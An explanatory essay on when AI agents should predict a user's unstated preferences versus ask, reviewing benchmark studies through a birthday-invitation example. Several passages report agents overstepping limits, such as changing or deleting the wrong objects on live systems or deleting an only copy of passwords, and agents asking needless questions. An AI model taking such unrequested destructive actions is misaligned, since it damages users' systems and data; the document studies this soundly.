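# Predicting a user's answer or asking for it when the preference is not yet formed

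## Questions that arise while an agent is working

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task for a person over many steps. It may search the web, read and send email, fill in forms and spend money through accounts the person has connected. The person who assigns the task is the user (some of the literature says "principal"), and their wishes should settle anything the instructions leave open. Nearly every such task contains choices that the user did not mention. When an agent reaches one, it can predict what the user would say and carry on, or it can stop and ask. Deciding which to do is partly an engineering question, but it is also a philosophical one, because people often have not made up their minds about the choice the agent faces.

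*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as giving an agent the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. That authority comes with a good deal of discretion over how to do the work, which the paper calls unavoidable. People delegate with short, high-level instructions, such as the paper's example, "fix a piece of code". There would be little point in delegating if they wrote out each step.

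Some of the resulting gaps are clear from the instruction. "Book a reasonable flight", an example from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the budget, which an agent could ask about before doing anything else. Other gaps appear only later. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent opens the order history and finds several shirts that the user could mean. It then finds that the larger size is out of stock. In another version of the errand, the size is available but the price has gone up. The user could hardly have covered all this in advance, since it depended on the state of a shop's website that the user had not looked at. Here, "execution-time ambiguity" means a choice that the instructions leave open and that comes to light only once the agent is working.

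It is hard to say how often these questions arise in ordinary use. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of test tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should complete and a nearly identical one in which it should hold back or ask. In 97 of the pairs (37%), the agent can discover the reason for holding back only by using its tools. That share reflects the test's design and doesn't estimate everyday frequency, but one of the cases shows why timing matters. An agent has to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some models cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and then told the user. By then, asking what the user preferred was much less useful than it would have been two steps earlier.

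An agent can also make a choice without noticing it. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults, giving the ages because youth tickets are probably cheaper. The agent finds a price, and the teacher checks it against the website and approves the purchase. At the door, the class owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such a result "task-valid" (it satisfies the request as worded) but not "user-valid" (it does not fit this user's circumstances). An agent can predict the user's answer or ask for it only after noticing that there is a choice to make.

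### The birthday invitations

Suppose a user gives an agent this instruction: "Mum turns 70 in June. Please send the invitations to the family and give the restaurant the numbers." The agent can read the user's address book, email and calendar. Partway through the task, it comes across two things that the instruction does not cover.

The restaurant's booking form has a field for dietary requirements. Question A is whether the user's sister needs a vegetarian meal. The user knows the answer but did not think to mention it.

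The agent also finds an uncle in the address book, the mother's brother, who fell out with the family years ago. Question B is whether to invite him. The user has never decided this. The user may have considered it once and pushed the thought away, but was not thinking of the uncle when typing the instruction.

The user's preference on question A is formed, meaning that the user already holds it and would report it in much the same way however the agent asked. (Strictly, the sister's diet is a fact and the preference is that she should get a meal she can eat, but the user could supply both without deliberating.) The preference on question B is unformed. The user has not decided and would work out an answer only in response to the question or the options that came with it. Psychologists have studied at length how people construct preferences in this way while choosing.

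A user may not have formed a preference even on a question that matters to them. They may have strong, conflicting feelings about the uncle and still have no preference about inviting him. Most people also have no settled view on the colour of the envelopes, but they would not mind the agent picking one. Many preferences are partly formed, as when a user leans towards leaving the uncle out but has never had to commit to it.

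Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) make a similar distinction for shopping agents in *Beyond expert users*. They argue that most designers assume an "expert user" who can state a preference on any feature of a product when asked. Their counterexample is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread) and so has no preference about it. They represent a user at any moment by the set of features the user has formed a preference about. An expert's set contains every feature, while a novice's contains only a few. The uncle's invitation would also be missing from the user's set, but for a different reason. The boot buyer lacks knowledge that an agent could supply, whereas the user knows the uncle well but hasn't yet decided.

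The two questions can look much the same to the agent, since it lacks the answer to both. Suppose the email archive shows that the sister ordered the mushroom risotto at the last two family dinners, and that the user once wrote to a cousin that the uncle "made his choice". A model might put 85% on a vegetarian meal and 85% on leaving the uncle out. The first number is the probability of something the user could confirm at once, but it is much less clear what the second is a probability of.

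### Facts, readings and choices not yet made

An agent can be stuck for different reasons. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) starts from where the missing information is. If it is in the world, the agent should look it up, and if the doubt is about the user's goal, the agent should ask the user. Whether the restaurant can seat thirty people is a missing fact, so the agent should check. The sister's diet is also a missing fact, but the agent could get it from the user, an old booking, or the sister herself.

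An agent that is unsure what an instruction means has a different problem. Pu and colleagues distinguish requests that lack necessary information from requests with several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete but different result. "The family" in the birthday instruction may or may not include second cousins. If the user had a rough circle of people in mind, one reading is right and the agent has to work out which. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, addresses much of this problem with its guidance that requests be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally".

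Question B fits neither description well. The questions differ in what the user would have to do to answer them. The user has to remember something to answer the question about the sister's meal, say what "the family" meant to answer the one about the second cousins, and make a decision to answer the one about the uncle.

Question B can't be settled by asking whether "the family" includes him, because the user hadn't thought about him either way and so had no intended meaning to recover. If the user replied "well, I did say the family", they would be making a decision but wording it as an interpretation. Question B also depends partly on facts, such as whether the mother would like to see her brother and whether he would come. An agent might find some of this out, and it could affect the decision, but there would still be a choice to make.

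Researchers who build and test agents have mostly left this last kind of case aside. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* treats the user's goal as something that already exists but is hidden from the agent. Pu and colleagues classify preference elicitation as a case of several valid interpretations. Chen and colleagues make the assumption most explicit. They simulate the user with a language model that holds a list of question-and-answer pairs, each recording something the user knows and the agent does not. When the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". This is a sensible way to make a test repeatable, and question A could easily be on the list, but someone would have to invent an answer to question B before adding it. It would also be much stranger for a real user to say "decide it yourself" about the uncle than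 about a needless question.

### Predicting or asking

The agent can follow one of two basic policies. The first is to form a predicted answer, an estimate of what the user would say if asked, and act on it. The agent marks the sister as vegetarian, leaves the uncle off the list and sends the invitations. The second is to write to the user and wait for a reply.

*AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait, ask while carrying on with the work, carry on and flag their assumptions, carry on and treat an assumption as established, or silently drop the affected part of the job. Flagging an assumption is clearly better than saying nothing, but it may not be enough for invitations, because the user would read "I assumed you would not want your uncle there" only after thirty other relatives had received their cards.

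Asking every time burdens the user. Pu and colleagues, who consider workflows of dozens to hundreds of successive actions, list three drawbacks. The user has to break off from other work, the task stalls until a reply comes, and too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. They conclude that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information (how much learning it before making a decision is expected to improve that decision) outweighs these drawbacks. Users complain both when agents ask too little and when they ask too much. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 reports of delegation failures from Reddit. In 276 of them an agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it had asked when it should have proceeded. These counts are weak evidence of how often each failure happens, since the same researchers found that complaints on Reddit did not track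 what users reported experiencing when shown concrete scenarios.

People also want different arrangements for different tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than anything to do with mental health, physical health or their profession. From the free-text answers, Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", with the AI doing much of the work while a human keeps some involvement or the final say. Under 9% of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision, so the evidence that people want the final say is limited, though other respondents may have taken it for granted. The paper opens with a sketch of a woman who lets an agent rebook a flight and answer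 her landlord, then hesitates when it offers to write up her therapy journal. Her boundary falls between tasks, but the one in the birthday example falls within a single task, and an agent with permission to "send the invitations" has no obvious signal that it has crossed it.

Developers' guidance leaves the model to judge when to ask. Anthropic wants Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what the user wants, to avoid piling up assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Both passages apply to the examples of the sister's meal and the uncle without distinguishing between them.

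### The dispute

One side holds that a capable model can usually infer the answer and should spare the user the interruption. People delegate a task so that they can stop thinking about it. A good assistant also acts on much that nobody told it. Anthropic's document describes implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out the goal, such as not switching a program to another coding language. On this view, the uncle is a harder case of the same kind of inference. The user's years of messages, habits and loyalties make one reply more likely than the other, and an old friend of the family could probably guess which.

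The other side replies that for question B there is no preference yet to infer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that when a user's intents are not yet formed, "there is nothing to surface". If the agent supplies an answer anyway, the model's own tendencies may determine who comes to the party, while the result looks like something the user wanted. This is called substitution, and it can happen without bad intent or visible error.

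Kim and colleagues, however, were criticizing clarifying questions. A user who does not know what tone an essay should have cannot answer "what kind of tone do you want?", and someone who has avoided thinking about an uncle for years may be no more able to answer "shall I invite him?". So the objection, if sound, applies to asking as well as predicting. Their model also offers some support for predicting. It assumes that people have latent leanings which become definite when they see the right option, though they acknowledge that in practice some people may start with no direction and form their intent entirely through the interaction. If the user has a latent leaning about the uncle, a prediction might capture it. If not, it is hard to say what the prediction would be getting right. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these is more usual among people who have not made up their minds.

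The prediction in dispute is what the user would say if the agent texted them this afternoon, given what they currently know and feel. That may differ from what they would conclude after ideal reflection, with all the facts and unlimited time. Anthropic uses a standard closer to ideal reflection elsewhere in the same document, where it counts reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. If asked today about inviting the uncle, the user might reply "God, no, leave him out", but after a long evening with their mother they might want him there. An agent that invited him based on that later view would be overruling the answer it expected to get.

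## Guessing or asking when the user already has an answer

In most work on agents, an open choice is one where the user knows the answer and the agent doesn't. This is true of the sister's meal, so the agent only has to decide whether getting the answer is worth the trouble.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p, acting on a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs the user c. If the agent guesses, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the user pays c and the agent acts on the correct answer. So it should ask when

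(1 − p)L > c.

The left side is the value of information in this simple case.

In the birthday task, suppose that a wrong order would mean a ten-minute call to the restaurant for the user (L), and that reading and answering a message takes one minute (c). If the agent is 95% sure that the sister is vegetarian, guessing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, which is less than the minute a question would take, so it should fill in the form. At 85%, the confidence it had after finding two orders of mushroom risotto, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so it should ask. Guessing and asking break even at a confidence of p = 1 − c/L, which is 90% here. An agent at 85% could also search the archive for a third dinner, which takes none of the user's time and might show whether she is vegetarian.

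The agent has to estimate all three numbers. The ten-minute figure assumes that someone notices the mistake before the party. If the sister is served lamb at her mother's seventieth, the user might gladly have spent an hour to prevent it. With L at 60 minutes, the agent should ask even when it is 95% sure. The probability p is also the agent's own estimate, so an overconfident agent could follow the rule exactly and still ask too rarely.

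Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how many came before it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. Someone who has approved the last thirteen requests may not read the fourteenth closely. Asking then takes the user's time without guaranteeing the considered answer that the simple rule assumes.

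Agents can adjust how often they ask questions if they are told how much the user minds being interrupted. In some trials, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was in a live session, waiting to answer questions. In others, they told it that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 trials in each condition, the model asked the patient user 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress was 39.3% when it couldn't ask at all, 56.0% with the executive and 64.9% with the patient user. So 124 questions raised the score by 16.7 points, and 142 more raised it by only another 8.9. This is roughly what one would hope for from a model that asks where the answers matter most, though few real users begin a task by saying how much they mind being interrupted.

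### When the answer arrives

The rule covers a single moment, when the agent either guesses or asks. On a long task, the agent can also ask later, after it has built on its guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this delay does.

The study used 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information. The tasks came from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs using online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or context.

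The agent could not ask for the missing information, so the researchers sent it at a fixed point in the run, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start, and separately with no clarification. They did over 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. Newer models have since superseded all four.

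The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Information supplied | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
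| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start, but learning it at 70% no longer helped. One task asked for an export suitable for spreadsheet analysis. The user wanted CSV, but without clarification the models produced JSON, a format for programmers. When the clarification came halfway through, two of the three models had already built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

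This is the study's most striking result, but it comes from 18 combinations of task and model. Successes fell from 14 (0.78) to 7 (0.39).

Information about missing inputs lost its value more gradually as it was delayed. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database and may find the right one before the user's message arrives. Delay still wasted effort. On TheAgentCompany, the share of pre-message actions that a fully informed run would not have included rose from zero, when the message came 10% of the way through the run, to 21.7%, when it came at 90%. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the figure is an upper limit on the waste.

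Gulati and colleagues' results show that late clarification can still help an agent, although their abstract claims that deferring any type of clarification past the midpoint is worse than never getting it. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents given constraint information at 90% scored 0.68, against 0.56 for agents never given it, and late information about goals and inputs helped too. The researchers acknowledge in the body of the paper that the constraint results stayed above the baseline at every point. The abstract's claim does hold for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents told at 90% succeeded less often than agents never told (0.25 against 0.33). On TheAgentCompany, agents failed every constraint task under all conditions, so those tasks offer no evidence either way.

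They explain the declines by what they call commitment. Write VOI_d(t) for the value of learning a missing piece of type d at time t, and C_d(t) for the share of the agent's actions up to then that depend on it. Their inequality is

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t)).

If 40% of the work already depends on a guess about the goal, learning the goal can be worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. The idea is sensible, but commitment has to be defined as the share of the whole task that is already fixed. Otherwise, an agent whose first action depended on the goal would have a commitment of 100%, and the inequality would make learning the goal worthless with nearly the whole task still ahead.

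The inequality also assumes that nobody can undo a committed action. That is true of an invitation once it has gone out, but much less true of code. This may be why late information kept so much of its value on SWE-Bench Pro, where learning the goal at 90% still closed about two-thirds of the gap between never knowing it and knowing it from the start. Timing also made less difference there because some of the coding tasks took a model only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

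Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The instructions told all three that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would ask without being told to.

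The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. That may be right, but the finding that learning the goal helps only within a narrow early window comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point. Asking more often was also not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, though the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

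### Whether agents notice that they should ask

The tasks in the timing study came from a larger collection by Pu and colleagues, who used a language model to create 285 incomplete instructions by deleting details from complete ones. They then ran agents on each version several times to see whether the deletion mattered. Their main experiment used GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models (Flash and Pro) and the 4.5 versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, all since superseded. Averaged across models, success on MCP-Atlas was 96% with complete instructions, 44% with incomplete ones, and 73% with incomplete ones when the agents could ask a simulated user questions. Asking questions raised success much less on TheAgentCompany (from 30% to 37%) and SWE-Bench Pro (from 73% to 79%).

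The agents did not always use their questions well. GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of its MCP-Atlas trials and gained less per question than any other agent. On the 20 tasks where agents could reliably work out the missing information themselves, its success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask. That is a difference of only two tasks, but it suggests that an unnecessary question can make an agent less likely to succeed, as well as waste the user's time.

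Agents also seem to notice a missing detail more easily than a vague one. In another test with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues compared deleting a detail with replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The success rate was 29.6% after deletion and 19.2% after vague substitution. They suggest that a vague phrase invites a confident wrong assumption, while an obvious gap may prompt a question. If so, an instruction like "send the invitations to the family" is risky because it seems complete.

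*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether agents notice that information is missing and whether they can use the answer when they ask for it. The researchers took 500 bug reports, had a model shorten each to a vague summary, and compared agents given the full report, only the summary, or the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report. The agents hardly ever asked questions unless required to. When they were required to, success rose by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

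Even when encouraged to ask, most models could not reliably tell a complete report from an incomplete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could, with 89% and 84% accuracy. The other models were Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder, and all six are now old. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also noticed that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled a gap correctly from its internal knowledge, and they suspect this inflated its score. The reports are public, and a model trained on one can appear to have guessed well what the user wanted.

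*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 211 research questions containing 463 ambiguities, such as a description that fits several people or several editions of a work. The agent meets each ambiguity partway through a chain of searches, and a simulated user has a clue that would resolve it. The best of eleven models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached the right final answer 43.1% of the time, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

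When the models did ask, between 79% and 95% of their questions were accurate. Their main problem was recognizing when they needed to ask. Qwen3.6-Max's questions were the most accurate, but it almost never asked any. Warning the models in their instructions that the request might be ambiguous made them much better at detecting ambiguity, but raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Tao and colleagues also found that agents that kept searching when they should have asked often did worse than agents that guessed. Searching is the right way to find a missing fact, but it can't show which of two editions the user had in mind.

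### Guesses that break things

Ji and colleagues studied guesses that damage something, whereas a bad guess in those tests produces a wrong answer or a failed task. They wrote 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting a stale branch of code or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways. Some versions named the exact object, while others used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. The versions also varied in whether the job was on a contained system or on a shared or live one where a mistake would spread. They tested five combinations of model and agent program, drawn from three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) and three programs, with no human confirming the actions.

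When agents acted, the result depended mostly on how clearly the instruction identified the target. In these runs, the agent did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the object, but only 8.6% of the time when the wording was vaguest. With the vaguest wording, it changed something it should have left alone 75.1% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, also counts only runs in which they acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

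The rule for asking explains why these agents did badly. An agent should become more willing to stop as its guess becomes less certain and as the damage from a mistake grows. Some agents did act less often when the target was vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, acted in 65.3% of runs when the target was clear and 36.4% when it was vaguest, although DeepSeek-v4 barely changed (82.9% and 81.3%). Hardly any agents responded to the stakes. Overall, they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones. Only the wording conveyed the higher stakes, so an agent that inspected the system might have seen no difference. Still, an agent should be more cautious when it is told that a database is live.

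The agents asked more often when the instruction identified the object less clearly. As the purpose grew vaguer, though, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked more at first and then less, falling from 63.1% to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues think this is because an agent that doesn't know which object the user means can list the candidates and have the user pick one, whereas a vague purpose leaves it with nothing definite to ask about.

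*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies limits that the user never thought to state. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing some obvious rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An agent that deletes everything has tidied the folder but destroyed something the user certainly wanted to keep. The user's preference was already fully formed, even though it had never come up.

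Qu and colleagues wrote 76 such scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had consented to. With Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, the agent overstepped in none of the scenarios with the block and in 17.1% without it. People may mistake this widely quoted result for a finding about Claude, because Claude Code is Anthropic's program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the block and 15.8% without it.

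The researchers picked these scenarios by hand. When they varied several other features at random across 500 scenarios, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. So stating the limits clearly helps in some situations, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help in ordinary use.

The program around the model made a larger difference. Across the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues class as a design that asks before continuing. Ji and colleagues similarly found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program and 10.5% in an independent one, where it tended to stop without asking anything. They suspect that the Codex program gives the model an explicit tool for asking. Whether an agent guesses or asks therefore depends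 partly on how the program is built, so a single rate for "Claude" or "GPT" can be misleading.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these tests also have newer successors, so the exact rates are out of date. Lim and Neo (2026) studied more recent models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* and measured average overreach at 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, though some situations still provoked it often.

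### Filling in answers from what most people want

An agent can guess a user's answer from what other people tend to choose. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, built a mathematical model of a tool that can either guess this way or ask the user.

Each user has n yes-or-no preferences that the request leaves out. Users come from two groups. One group starts with "yes" to everything and the other with "no" to everything, and then each preference flips with some fixed probability below one half, so that people resemble their group without matching it exactly. The tool knows the size of the groups and the flip rate, but not which group this user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences, fills in the rest, and gets B of them wrong. The user's benefit is

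U = n − k − B.

A question here carries the same penalty as a wrong guess. Under the rule for a single choice, no question would be worth asking, since (1 − p)L cannot exceed c when L = c. Questions are worth asking in this model only because preferences are correlated, so one answer is evidence about the others.

With ten preferences, two groups of equal size and a flip rate of 10%, a tool that asks no questions gets half the preferences wrong on average, so U averages 5. If it asks about one preference, each of the others will match the answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The tool then expects 9 × 0.18 = 1.62 mistakes, and U is 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. The question is worth asking only because the answer helps the tool predict the other nine preferences. At a flip rate of 40%, the probability of a match falls to 52% and U falls to 4.68, so the tool does better without asking.

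If the flip rate stays at 10% but nine users in ten belong to the same group, a tool that asks nothing and gives everyone the majority's answers scores 8.2 on average. Asking one question lowers the average to 7.38, and with two or more it cannot exceed 8, so asking nothing is the best policy on average. The tool then gets nine out of ten preferences right for a user in the majority and one out of ten for a user in the minority.

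Park and colleagues draw the general conclusion that a tool which maximizes average benefit will systematically underserve people with unusual preferences, and will do so most when they are few. They also tried the approach on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, with the cost of a question set at 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. As they gave more weight to the people who came off worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. (In the two-group model, a strong enough concern for the worst-off eventually brings the number back down to zero. Questions cost more there, and asking everything leaves every user with a benefit of nothing.)

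An agent filling in the restaurant's form for thirty relatives also has reason to guess. "No dietary requirements" is right for nearly all of them, so asking about any particular cousin seems hardly worthwhile. But that guess is wrong for the guest with a nut allergy. The basic rule can handle this case if the agent sets L high enough for that guest, but an agent that has learned only what is usual may not do so.

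### The stored answer

All of these tests have a correct answer set before the agent starts. Pu and colleagues give the deleted text to the simulated user, who tells the agent to use its best judgment about anything else. Gulati and colleagues send the same kind of deleted text directly to the agent. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* has the full fault report and replies "I don't have that information" to questions the report doesn't cover. Tao and colleagues give their simulated user a prepared clue and require every research question to have an objectively verifiable answer. Ji and colleagues have no simulated user, but they score each run against one intended safe action and acknowledge that an agent could get no credit for a different but defensible action.

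This is a reasonable way to test agents on questions like the sister's meal, although it slightly overstates the value of asking because the simulated user is always available, never irritated and never mistaken. That doesn't affect the broad finding that agents often fail to notice when they need an answer.

For the uncle, a researcher would have to invent the stored answer. Suppose it is "do not invite". An agent that leaves him out without asking scores a success for a good guess. An agent that asks is told "no, leave him out" and scores a success for a good question. Either result would look like evidence about how to handle the uncle, even though the researcher made the only decision. A real user might say "I don't know", ask what the mother wants, or give an answer that depended on how the agent phrased the question. A simulated user with a stored answer can do none of these things.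 The shopping research by Saracay and colleagues is an exception because it allows for users who have not yet formed a preference.

An example from Park and colleagues comes close to the same difficulty. A woman planning a trip to an unfamiliar city does not know what type of visitor she is, so the tool asks whether she would rather see one place or another and infers the rest. In the model, she already prefers one of the two places and only has to report it, but someone who has never been to the city may well be forming that preference as she answers.

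## How models predict what a user would say, and how often they are right

An agent sending birthday invitations has to choose the wording, decide whether a couple gets one card or two, and work out whether to write to a teenage nephew directly or through his parents. If it asked about everything its instructions leave open, it would never finish, and the user doesn't want to be asked about any of these details. An agent that handles them well has predicted dozens of the user's answers without anyone noticing. People who favour prediction can fairly say that agents already work this way most of the time, and that an agent should need a reason to ask.

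They can also say that the agent sometimes has better information than the user. The user may believe that the sister still eats fish, while the archive shows what she ordered last month. Ten years of messages may also reveal more about how the user treats the family than a reply about the uncle typed between two meetings. A model can predict the user's answer before the user has decided anything, as long as the user's replies are regular enough to guess. An agent has to predict even when it might ask, because the rule for when to ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be right.

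How good this case is depends largely on how often the guesses are right.

### The evidence an agent has

To predict a user's answer, an agent can use the instruction, the task's files and other context, earlier conversations, and what it has learned about people in general. In the birthday task, "Mum turns 70" suggests a warm tone. The address book suggests who might come, and old restaurant orders suggest what they eat. Many assistants also keep a memory of past conversations, in which the user may have mentioned the feud, though stored preferences introduce their own errors. When these sources don't help, the model relies on patterns in its training text, for example that small children rarely get their own invitations.

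For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, who modelled when to ask a question, are a different team.) A language model then predicted how each person would answer survey questions. For a revision from late 2026, the researchers checked 200 of the interviews to see how much they revealed about the survey answers. Participants had stated their answer to about one survey question in ten, and the answer could be inferred from what they said for about four in ten more. Someone who mentioned being enrolled in school, for example, probably had no supervisor at work. For the other half of the questions, the model presumably had to rely on its general sense of the person and of people like them.

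A small amount of personal evidence was enough for most of the model's accuracy. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the share of answers the model got right fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is encouraging for an agent that has a few hundred emails and no interview. But the interviewer deliberately covered a broad range of topics, while an inbox may contain a lot about invoices and nothing about family.

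### From evidence to an answer

An agent usually infers the answer directly. For example, it reads that the user's sister ordered risotto twice and concludes that she is probably vegetarian. It often does this without a separate step, filling in the form with the most likely entry, and its record of the task may not show that it guessed.

A developer can instead have a model simulate the user's reply. The program puts its information about the person into the prompt (the text that the model receives) and tells the model to answer as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. Park and colleagues built theirs by putting the whole interview in the prompt. The two methods can give different answers to a question like whether to invite the uncle. A model reasoning directly might conclude that the user has mixed feelings and hasn't decided, but a simulated user who has to choose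 between "invite" and "leave out" will choose one, even if the real user couldn't.

The third method is to train a model on people's own data. Park and colleagues took Qwen3.5-27B, a model with freely downloadable weights, and trained it further on their participants' answers. When it also had a person's interview and survey data, its predictions of personality traits correlated with the person's own results at 0.84, close to the 0.86 that Claude Opus 5.5 reached from a prompt alone. This model learned from the whole group how self-descriptions go with answers. It was not a separate model of each person, and one person's data might be too thin to train one. (Medical ethicists have debated similar predictors for patients who can no longer speak for themselves.)

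Whichever method it uses, the agent can produce a single answer or a distribution, such as 85% for leaving the uncle out and 15% for inviting him. A single answer is enough to fill in a form, but the agent needs the distribution to decide whether to ask the user.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a twin that answered survey questions on a seven-point scale in place of a paid survey-taker and used its own confidence to decide when to ask that person. Its confidence was the probability that the model assigned to the number it was about to write. If that was above 75%, the twin's answer stood, and otherwise the question went to the person. The twin kept 51.1% of the questions. On those, it missed the person's own answer by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.22 points over all the questions, which implies a miss of about 1.5 points on the questions it passed on. The model's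 confidence was therefore somewhat useful for deciding when to ask, but an average miss of almost a full point is large on a scale that spans only six points.

### What developers want models to infer

Developers increasingly encourage users to specify less. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, told a Y Combinator audience that users often make the mistake of giving the model "way over-specific instructions", Mint reported. He recommended treating it "like you would a coworker". His example was a user who dictates each step in order, so his advice is mostly about how the work gets done, and less about letting the model work out what the user wants. Cherny also considers it very important to give the model a way to check its own output, which requires someone to decide first what a good result would look like.

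Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, has recommended "lazy prompting", or writing a quick, imprecise request and adding details only if the result disappoints. He recommends it only when the user can quickly judge whether the output is right, as when debugging code. An invitation to the uncle doesn't meet that condition, because the user can't try it out and then add details.

On 19 October 2026, Palazzolo reported in The Information's *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* that Anthropic was preparing a model with better reasoning and intuition than its existing ones. The evidence was thin because it came from one person who had used the model, according to EconoTimes' *User Says Unreleased Anthropic Model May Infer Intent From Brief Requests*, and Anthropic had disclosed no benchmark results, name or launch date. In one coding example, a user reports a single bug,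 and the model might identify a wider class of problems behind it. It would then use its reading of the user's purpose to choose a useful question, such as whether to fix the whole class, and let the user decide.

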